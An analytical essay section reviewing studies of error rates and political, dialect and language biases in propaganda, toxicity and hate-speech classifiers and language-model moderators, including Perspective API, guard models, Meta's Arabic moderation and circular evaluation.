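Most phrase-level propaganda datasets cover Western or Arabic news. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) adds one with 1,266 articles about two major political events in India. Nine annotators with different political views marked 3,922 phrases and labelled them using 20 propaganda techniques. Recruiting annotators who disagree politically is sensible because people overlook propaganda for their own side.

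Loaded language accounts for 9% of the instances here, compared with 34% in the 2019 corpus. The most common techniques are smears (22%) and bare assertion (14%), neither of which is on the 2019 list. Some of the difference must come from the lists themselves, since an annotator who chose "smear" might have chosen "name calling" if "smear" had not been an option. But a detector trained on the 2019 corpus to rely mainly on emotive wording might miss much of what these annotators marked.

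Afroz and colleagues found agreement of 0.63, which isn't comparable with the figures of 0.30 and 0.34. They used a different measure and calculated it after several rounds of training, on just 20 articles with 46 marked phrases. They had deliberately included difficult cases.

### Do language models see propaganda that people missed?

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six techniques in the 2019 corpus. These are GPT-4's results when it got a definition but no worked example:

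| Technique | Flagged phrases that match the labels (precision) | Labelled phrases found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 21.3% | 38.5% |
| Loaded language | 11.1% | 38.9% |
| Appeal to fear | 5.4% | 42.7% |
| Flag-waving | 5.2% | 17.7% |
| Doubt | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 4.3% | 52.6% |

On this evidence, about nine in ten of the phrases GPT-4 flagged as loaded language were false alarms. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that the model may instead have found instances the annotators missed.

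Some of the model's extra phrases are surely real instances that the annotators missed, but that can't easily account for precision this low. If the annotators missed between 4,200 and 5,600 instances, as the rough estimate above suggests, a perfect detector would still have a precision of about 60%. For missed instances to explain the result, the annotators would have to have missed far more instances of doubt and exaggeration than of other techniques. A more likely cause is that the prompt asked about one technique at a time, which may encourage a model to find it. Researchers could settle the question by mixing the model's extra phrases with phrases the annotators had marked, and asking new annotators to judge both without knowing which was which.

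All three models are old, but the corpus still seems difficult for newer mid-sized models. Afroz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, and its average F1 score was 0.24 on the 2019 corpus and 0.41 on their own corpus. They didn't test the strongest current models.

### Which genres have measured error rates?

The original study of the 2019 corpus included a simpler task, in which a classifier only had to decide whether a sentence contained any of the 18 techniques. Its precision was 60.4% and its recall 61.6%, and 23.9% of the sentences contained a technique. The conversion used earlier for gender-queer writers' posts gives

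false positive rate = 0.616 × (0.239 / 0.761) × (0.396 / 0.604) ≈ 0.13

An average article in the corpus has 47 lines. If about 36 of them contain no propaganda, the classifier will wrongly flag four or five of those, so a flagged line is weak evidence that an article contains propaganda.

The classifiers of Faye and colleagues were 99.7% accurate, so they wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of mainstream articles, assuming the test set had the same mix of articles as the whole collection. Jose and colleagues compared their article-level detector with three annotators on 200 articles written by the language model Llama 3.1.

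| Kind of text | Share of harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Sentences in news articles, mostly from propagandistic outlets | About 13% |
| Mainstream reports on Russia and Ukraine, from outlets apparently seen in training | At most about 1.5% |
| News articles written by Llama 3.1 | 0% to 11%, depending on the annotator |
| Editorials, sermons, campaign speeches, satire, criticism of Western governments | No measured rate |

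People worry most about the genres in the last row. There are good reasons to suspect that detectors misjudge them, but these studies don't measure how often. Measuring this would first require a definition under which an editorial or a sermon can count as harmless.

### Bias against one side, or different behaviour?

People on both the left and the right accuse automated moderation of political bias, and the propaganda datasets give the right some reason for concern. The 13 propagandistic outlets in the 2019 corpus are mostly on the American right, among them Frontpage Magazine and VDARE. A classifier trained on the corpus could learn to treat conservative subjects as signs of propaganda, and would see few examples of left-wing propaganda. But the outlets may be on the list because they publish more propaganda, and a skewed list doesn't prove that the classifier is unfair. In the British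 election study, the results imply nearly equal average propaganda scores, about 0.25 for Labour supporters and 0.27 for Conservative supporters. Without correct labels for the tweets, even equal scores wouldn't show that Proppy was equally accurate for both groups.

Political skew can also enter before labelling. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of the same language model extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts, then trained all the copies on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning versions were better at detecting it against white people and men. Each side's models also tended to be stricter about misinformation from the other side's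 media.

The labelled examples were identical, so labels can't explain these differences. The experiment shows that one-sided pretraining can skew a classifier in either direction. It doesn't show how far ordinary language models lean, because developers train them on a mixture of sources, and it didn't test propaganda detection.

Unequal treatment of political groups is not in itself proof of bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang et al., 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This was still true when a politically balanced group of ordinary people rated the sites, and even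 when only Republicans did.

A platform that suspended accounts for sharing such links would therefore suspend more conservatives, even if it ignored users' politics. The study doesn't show that Twitter worked this way, since the researchers couldn't see why it had suspended each account. They also judged links by site, so an accurate article on a low-quality site counted against whoever shared it. This is the weakness of source-level labels again, although the Republican ratings make it hard to blame the result on liberal raters.

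Counting flags can't separate the two explanations. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts from each side of politics and flags 125 from side A and 275 from side B. These invented figures show two ways in which that could happen:

| | Side A | Side B, if its behaviour differs | Side B, if the classifier is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 240 | 80 |
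| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 35 | 195 |
| Total flagged | 125 | 275 | 275 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

To find out whether a classifier flags one side's posts more often because of bias or because of a real difference in behaviour, researchers need labels that people on both sides have reason to trust. They could remove names and logos from the posts, have a politically balanced panel label them using a written rule, and then compare the classifier's error rates for the two sides. If the rates are equal, the extra flags reflect a difference in behaviour, at least under that rule. If the side flagged more often also has a higher false positive rate, the classifier is biased against it. Relabelling the training texts would then help to show whether the original labels caused the bias.

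A second test is to swap the parties' names in otherwise identical texts. If a classifier flags "Republicans are destroying this country" but passes the same sentence about Democrats, differences in behaviour can't explain the result. The test only detects bias that depends on the names, so it would miss a classifier that reacts to one side's favourite subjects.

Even if a classifier has equal error rates for both parties, people may disagree politically about the rule it enforces. A ban on links to unreliable websites may affect one party more, while a ban on swearing at politicians may affect the other. Platforms cannot decide which of these to forbid by measuring the classifier's errors.

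## Languages other than English

Swapping one party's name for another's leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged. Between languages every word changes, so it is harder to tell whether a classifier treats both equally. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, avoided this problem by changing a word or phrase in English sentences of the kind people write in India. Perspective API gave these toxicity scores:

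| Sentence with an Indian word | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| "Looks at these presstitutes…" | 0.18 | "Looks at these prostitutes in the press…" | 0.71 |
| "Madarchod, let it go!" | 0.10 | "Motherfucker, let it go!" | 0.97 |

A Tamilian is a Tamil person, "presstitute" is an insult for journalists, and "madarchod" is the Hindi equivalent of "motherfucker". With a threshold of 0.7, a website would have flagged the harmless sentence containing "Tamilian" and allowed both insults.

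A classifier trained on few texts from a community classifies that community's posts by their resemblance to abuse from elsewhere. As a result, it can both flag ordinary posts that share a word or subject with that abuse and miss real abuse in words that its labelled examples don't cover.

To find such words, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in one country's tweets with high Perspective scores. They put these words into 33 template sentences, grouped them by their effect on the score, and asked 25 people in each country how offensive they were. Indian raters found words like "Muslim" and "feminist", which raised the score, no more offensive than words that hardly changed it, but they did object to local insults that had little effect on the score. Nigerian raters, however, found the words presumed harmless slightly more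 offensive than those Perspective was presumed to underrate, so outsiders can misjudge which words are harmless.

These scores date from when Perspective used a separate model for each language. That design made it handle mixed-language text poorly, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which presents a multilingual replacement.

### Scarce labels and translated labels

Even a widely spoken language can lack labelled texts. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reported in October 2021 that Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook by 2020. But according to an internal document leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, "they barely have enough content to train and maintain the Arabic classifier". Another document estimated that training a hate speech classifier properly for one market takes 4,000 manual reviews a day. In 2020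 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two Ethiopian languages, according to a document described by TechCentral.

The labels that do exist can be poor. The digital rights group EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inaccurate and inconsistent labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets. One reason was that developers had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages.

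Developers who lack labelled texts in a language often translate English training texts and keep the labels, which can lead a classifier both to flag harmless writing and to miss abuse. If a slur has no equivalent in the other language, the translation may use a milder word, and the label "hateful" then teaches the classifier that the milder word is abusive. Insults that exist only in the other language never appear in the translated texts. Even an accurate translation can have the wrong label, because cultures differ over what is offensive, as *Translate, then Detect* (2025) points out. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to translate Arabic hate speech data into Urdu. The translations preserved the main patterns of hate speech but were inaccurate on dialect, slang and sarcasm.

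An operator can instead translate each new post into English and give it to an English classifier, which is usually better trained. But that classifier can judge only the meaning that the translation preserves. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) tested GPT models on detecting hate speech against LGBTQ people and found that the loss of meaning is a particular problem for this task.

### Why German scored as more toxic

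The same score can also mean different things in different languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.026 for the Italian ones. To test whether German speakers were ruder about vaccines, the researchers machine-translated the tweets into English, and the median for the German tweets fell to 0.012.

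Italian tweets scored about the same before and after machine translation into English, which suggests that the English scores are not lower just because translation can soften a text by dropping swearwords. Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, a fairer comparison because both versions are translations. They report similar results but give no figures. German Wikipedia summaries, which are unlikely to contain insults, also scored higher than English ones.

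The researchers then simulated moderation on 10,000 of the German tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more of them in German than in English translation. The median increase across all the thresholds tested was about 430%. Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these figures show that Perspective scored the two versions differently, but not how many removals would have been mistakes.

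Nogara and colleagues conclude that the bias is greatest for the tweets with the highest scores, because a tweet's German score correlated at 0.9 with the gap between its German and English scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the German score is part of the gap. The correlation would be about 0.7 even if the two scores were unrelated and equally spread out.

The cause remains unknown. A few scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the results for German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault inside the model. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained these repeated scores, and outsiders can't inspect the model.

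If a classifier's scores for German texts are just too high, an operator can set a higher threshold for German. This helps only if the classifier usually gives harmful German texts higher scores than harmless ones.

### Five systems against native speakers

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tested whether systems could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the sentences for HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless sentences, such as counter-speech, resembled hate speech, and the hateful ones contained no slurs, swearwords or explicit insults, so a system that relied on vocabulary would do badly.

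They tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard). For each, they calculated the chance that it would score a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. They compared these results with the accuracy of individual native speakers, which is on the same scale when averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

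| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine languages | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen3Guard was hardly better than the small one in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters, as many people write it online), but it was much better in the other nine languages. PolyGuard did just as badly in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although its training data covered Arabic and Hindi. A list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to how well a model classifies text in them.

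Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than the native speakers. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. The French native speakers had called 55% of the sentences labelled harmless hateful, so they set a low standard for the models to meet, and the labels on those sentences are open to dispute.

The error rates show what this means for users:

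| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Large Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In romanised Hindi, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both detect hate little better than chance. Each model's two error rates, the share of harmless sentences it flags and the share of hateful ones it misses, add up to about 97%. For a system that flags sentences at random, they add up to 100%. If it flags 30% of all sentences, it flags 30% of the harmless ones and misses 70% of the hateful ones. PolyGuard catches more hate than Qwen3Guard mainly because it flags more sentences of both kinds.

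A separate threshold for each language can't fix this, as the toxicity classifier's results show. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. In both languages, it ranked sentences only slightly better than chance, so moving the threshold would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

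PolyGuard wrongly flags harmless Arabic text and clearly under-detects hate in Arabic, but there is little evidence that it over-flags Arabic speakers more than speakers of other languages. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as the language it both over-flags and under-protects most, leaving aside romanised Hindi, where it missed an even higher share of hate. By their own calculation, however, the differences between languages in its false positive rate were no larger than chance would produce.

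All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. The paper argues that classifiers should judge a message by what it does instead of by the words it uses. Tuteliq develops this approach, so it benefits if existing systems look bad. The authors tested no Tuteliq product, and they share their code and each system's outputs. As they acknowledge, the results don't show that a system based on behaviour would do better.

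The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so PolyGuard would flag fewer than 60% of ordinary posts. The test also used the guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots. The hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates per language, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### A misleadingly low false positive rate

Four of the five systems had their lowest false-positive rates on romanised Hindi, but a low rate can mean that a system detects little in that language. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and matched nothing in Latin letters. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful sentences, so detection is possible in romanised Hindi.

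A system that can't process a language may flag very little of the text in it, whether harmless or hateful. In the extreme case, a platform with no Amharic classifier has an automated false positive rate of zero in Amharic. A fairness check that compared only false positive rates would identify Amharic speakers as the favoured group, even if they received a great deal of abuse.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

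A frequently quoted figure about Facebook comes from the leaked documents. In July 2026, EFF wrote that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Read literally, this is a false positive rate, and it would mean that Facebook had deleted most of what Arabic speakers posted.

WIRED traces the 77 percent figure to a December 2020 internal review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. It reports that the algorithms "wrongly flag posts 77 percent of the time". A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED the figure was wrong. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) gives the same percentage but attributes the errors to human moderators.

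The figure most likely means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless. As with the chess comments, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is tiny. If one post in 1,000 were terrorist content and a coin toss decided which posts to flag, 99.9% of the flags would be wrong, so WIRED's description of 77% as "worse than a coin flip" would be incorrect.

WIRED reports two other error rates from the documents, both for narrower groups. Reviewers wrongly acted on 90% of a set of posts by Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service. Nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been disabled without justification. People with good grounds for complaint are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all disabled accounts may have been lower.

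A September 2022 review by the consultancy BSR compared Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review on the advice of its Oversight Board. BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew, though both errors occurred in both languages. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

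"Per user" means BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. It had no data on how often each group broke the rules, and published no error rates because it judged Meta's data too unreliable to disclose in detail. So its finding doesn't show that a harmless Arabic post was more likely to be removed than a harmless Hebrew one. Arabic speakers may also have posted more about banned organisations, since Hamas governed Gaza and US law restricts support for it. Facebook's rules didn't exempt praise for what such an organisation did as a government.

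BSR also suggests that Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and that the reviewers' decisions then became training labels for the classifiers. BSR therefore thinks the Arabic classifiers are probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, but it doesn't measure the difference.

In one of the best-known errors of that month, an employee of an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to Facebook's blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

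Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024 it has identified the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them to moderators who are likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but gives no error rates from before or after the change. It also decided not to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, which makes it harder to find out whether its systems miss abuse against some groups more often than others.

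## Language models as labellers, filters and moderators

A trained classifier learns a community's slang only from its labelled examples. A current language model has learned from far more text than any team could label, and it can take a platform's written rules as instructions, so it could avoid many of the errors described so far. It could also make new errors, and a platform that used one model for every post would repeat them across the whole platform.

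### Moderating Bluesky

Some of the best evidence for language models comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which compared them with the existing moderation on the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled 1,000 random posts under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. The models then judged the same posts, using a policy of about 3,000 words. The published precision and recall imply that about 24 of the posts were harmful, and that the results were roughly these:

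| | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 10 | 31 |

Gemini's F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, which combines automated tools with human moderators. But each made about 21 mistakes. All of Bluesky's were harmful posts it missed, while most of Gemini's were harmless posts it flagged. Gemini is better only if missing a harmful post is worse than flagging a harmless one, which is easier to argue for threats than for rudeness.

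Gemini flagged about 1.3% of the harmless posts. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months of 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, a false positive rate of 1.3% would mean nearly 50,000 wrong flags a day. (The estimate rests on only 13 posts, so it is rough.)

With the full policy, neither model flagged any of a separate set of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This was an easy test, because such organisations rarely write in AAE or use reclaimed slurs. The study didn't compare errors between groups of users, and it gave the models each post without the surrounding conversation. It therefore supports the claim that language models can apply a written policy, but doesn't test whether they treat dialects and communities equally.

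Models and people also appear to find the same cases difficult. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, showed 1,854 Americans pairs of invented posts and asked which was more likely to break a policy. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) did the same task. When the two posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, and the models generated much more reasoning. A platform could use long reasoning as a sign that a post needs human review. But the study measured effort, not whether people and models chose the same post, and a model can answer quickly and still misjudge a post in a dialect it misunderstands.

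### Do current models agree with each other?

If two models apply the same rules differently, whether a user's post stays up may depend on which company's model the platform buys. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that vague definitions usually cause these disagreements. They wrote a long document defining each type of harm, with rulings on borderline cases; the one for harassment is over 300 lines. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) then used these documents to label 392 items from a safety benchmark.

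| Type of harm | Split decisions per 1,000, people | Split decisions per 1,000, models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, also examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that people had often flagged things that merely looked harmful, such as criticism of a politician, without working through the rules, and in this respect the models have an advantage.

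On real conversations with ChatGPT, models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long documents, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. Models can disagree this rarely overall and still disagree on many of the harmful conversations, because most conversations are harmless and easy to judge. If 5 in 1,000 contain hate speech, two models can agree on 997 and still disagree on three of those five.

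Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they can misread a dialect in the same way, just as annotators can.

Language models still disagree about contested posts. In the Bluesky study, one post combined a crude sexual insult to Christ with the same insult to the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude because of the language. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such disputes, but their agreement with each other was poor (kappa 0.27). In some of these disputes, Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen found no violation.

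In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested 14 leading models on 56 comments from Civil Comments. The best, a version of GPT-5.6, had a 90.5% chance of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one, compared with 84.0% for the weakest, Grok 4.6. That is too few comments for the models' exact order to mean much, and far too few to compare groups. People had disagreed about many of the comments, so the sample was harder than ordinary traffic.

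Yadav also tested a cheap commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of the comment's human raters agreed. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much the raters disagreed with each other. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human moderators would therefore let this model decide many disputed comments alone.

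A larger model doesn't necessarily judge disputed posts better. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2026) compared models of different sizes from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on social media posts. The largest models tended to do best on posts people agreed about, but often did worse than medium-sized ones on those they disagreed about.

### Errors in opposite directions

Researchers also use language models to label posts in bulk, either to train smaller classifiers or to measure public opinion. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open models as annotators. In one task, the existing labels marked 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as opposing it. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% of the tweets as opposing abortion, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% that way. All three labelled too many tweets as taking no side.

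Kotte attributes this to a preference for neutral answers on sensitive subjects. Another possible cause is that the models missed opinions that the tweets only hinted at. Kotte didn't test the two explanations separately, which would require tweets that hint just as indirectly at opinions on an uncontroversial subject. Either way, a researcher relying on these labels would have concluded that opponents of abortion were a minority in the set. Asking Mistral to reason step by step raised its estimate to 53.9%, but a prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%.

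On 500 tweets from a hate speech dataset, the models made very different mistakes:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share of hateful tweets (labels: 43.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones. These errors cancelled out, so its estimate of the number of hateful tweets was exactly right by accident. A team that checked only that total would have thought Zephyr was an excellent annotator. Mistral would catch most of the hateful tweets that Zephyr missed, but would wrongly flag about 100 more harmless ones than Zephyr did.

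These models have 7 billion parameters each and are far behind the current best, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how large the errors of GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.5 would be. Their results do show how much the choice of model can change the outcome, as did an earlier comparison of larger systems. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how Fasching and Lelkes built 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and gave them to seven systems.

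### Does a better definition help with reclaimed slurs?

If a model misjudges reclaimed slurs, an operator can explain them in the prompt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tried this with eight systems, including GPT-4o and several guard models, on the 300 texts containing "fag", "bitch" or the N-word that members of the affected groups had annotated. They compared the results with the annotators' majority view of whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

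Agreement was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and it was worst for the N-word. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about that often. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions. WildGuard, a guard model designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

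Definitions made Gemma 2 more accurate, but when they changed Llama 3's answers, the new answer was usually wrong. Telling ShieldGemma, another guard model, that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimate of the chance of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model simply became more lenient. That seems a little too harsh, since the estimate fell about twice as far for reclaimed uses, but the model may well have started to miss more abuse.

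The annotators answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, but the models apparently had no such instruction, so some of the disagreement may come from answering different questions. The annotators also often disagreed among themselves, which limits how closely any system could match them. All eight systems are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The audit shows that adding a definition isn't a reliable fix, but it doesn't show how often the best current models would misjudge these texts.

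### One sentence through the loop

Classifiers also influence what language models learn. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text (the pretraining data), and many first use a toxicity classifier to remove harmful documents. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

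If a filter removes the same share of documents from every language, a language that the classifier scores too high, as Perspective did with German, doesn't lose more text than the others. This doesn't protect dialects such as AAE, which is filtered together with all other English, so inflated scores can still cause more of it to be removed. A fixed share can also be far too large. If a filter removes 5% of a language's documents and only 1% are harmful, at least four fifths of the removed documents are harmless.

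Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective API to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores to label new datasets, then tested classifiers trained on those labels against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation.

The AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", which Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95% in 2019, shows what can happen. The sequence below is hypothetical, but each step follows a practice that Hartmann and colleagues describe, with 0.7 as the threshold:

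1. A developer removes the sentence from a language model's pretraining data. If the same happens to many similar sentences, the model has fewer chances to learn that "his ass" can simply mean "him".
2. A research team builds a hate speech dataset and uses Perspective to label it. The sentence gets the label "toxic" without anyone having read it, and a classifier trained on the dataset learns to flag similar ones.
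3. The team tests the classifier on other texts that Perspective has labelled. Flagging a harmless AAE sentence now counts as correct, and passing it counts as a mistake.
4. Another team uses Perspective to grade the language model's own writing. If the model writes the sentence, its toxicity rating gets worse, so a model that avoids AAE looks safer.

If Perspective mislabels a share *e* of the test texts and its labels are used as the answer key, a classifier that is always right scores only 1 − *e*, while one that copies all of Perspective's labels, including the mistakes, scores 100%. Finding out which classifier is better requires a sample labelled independently of Perspective.

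Some evidence suggests that efforts to reduce toxicity do make language models worse for AAE speakers. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested techniques that make a model's output less toxic, and found that they reduced the quality of the text models produced in response to AAE and to mentions of minority groups. They traced the problem to false cues in the toxicity datasets that the techniques rely on. But they detoxified existing models rather than pretraining new ones on filtered text, so their results don't measure the damage done in the first step above.

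Filters for writing quality, rather than toxicity, may be the main reason queer slang is removed from pretraining data. *SLAyiNG* (2025) compared how well a model predicted sentences containing particular slang terms with the scores those sentences got from the kinds of filter used on Dolma, a large pretraining collection. Prediction was significantly related to the quality scores but not to the toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, and a different toxicity filter could have a larger effect, but replacing the toxicity classifier might not bring the slang back.

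Using one classifier as the standard also makes results unstable. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. On another benchmark, rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models, although the models had not changed.

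Replacing Perspective with a language model can recreate the problem. A company can update the model behind a moderation service while keeping the same name. If one model both writes the labels and grades the classifiers trained on them, its mistakes again count as correct answers. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. They acknowledge that their account of this feedback loop is based on a literature review and qualitative evidence, so nobody yet knows how much each pass adds to the original error.

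### What Meta's averages leave out

In March 2026 Meta began using more advanced AI to moderate Facebook and Instagram while cutting its human moderation staff. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the systems removed legitimate posts and often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The complaint about other languages is plausible because guard models did poorly in Arabic and romanised Hindi, but the employees gave no error rates.

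Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that users can appeal. If the figures are right, the change is an improvement overall. They don't show whether it is an improvement for everyone, as these invented numbers for a platform with two languages illustrate:

| | Human moderators | AI |
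|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, English | 900 | 700 |
| Wrongful removals, Arabic | 100 | 170 |
| **Wrongful removals, total** | **1,000** | **870** |
| Violations found, English | 9,000 | 10,400 |
| Violations found, Arabic | 1,000 | 600 |
| **Violations found, total** | **10,000** | **11,000** |

The totals match Meta's figures, with 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Yet for Arabic speakers, wrongful removals rise by 70% and the number of violations caught falls by 40%. If a group accounts for a share *s* of the human moderators' mistakes, mistakes affecting that group could rise to 0.87/*s* times their old level without changing Meta's overall figure. For a group with 10% of the mistakes, that is 8.7 times as many.

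In Chen and Lee's moderation simulation, replacing a team that matched the US population with one that matched Reddit's moderators cut the share of toxicity removed for women from 17.5% to 12.1%, but barely changed it for men. An average across men and women would also have hidden this difference.

Counts of complaints can't substitute for error rates. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise may reflect more mistakes by the new systems, more rule-breaking, or more people who knew to contact the group. To show whom the remaining mistakes affect, Meta would have to publish false positive and false negative rates for each language and dialect.

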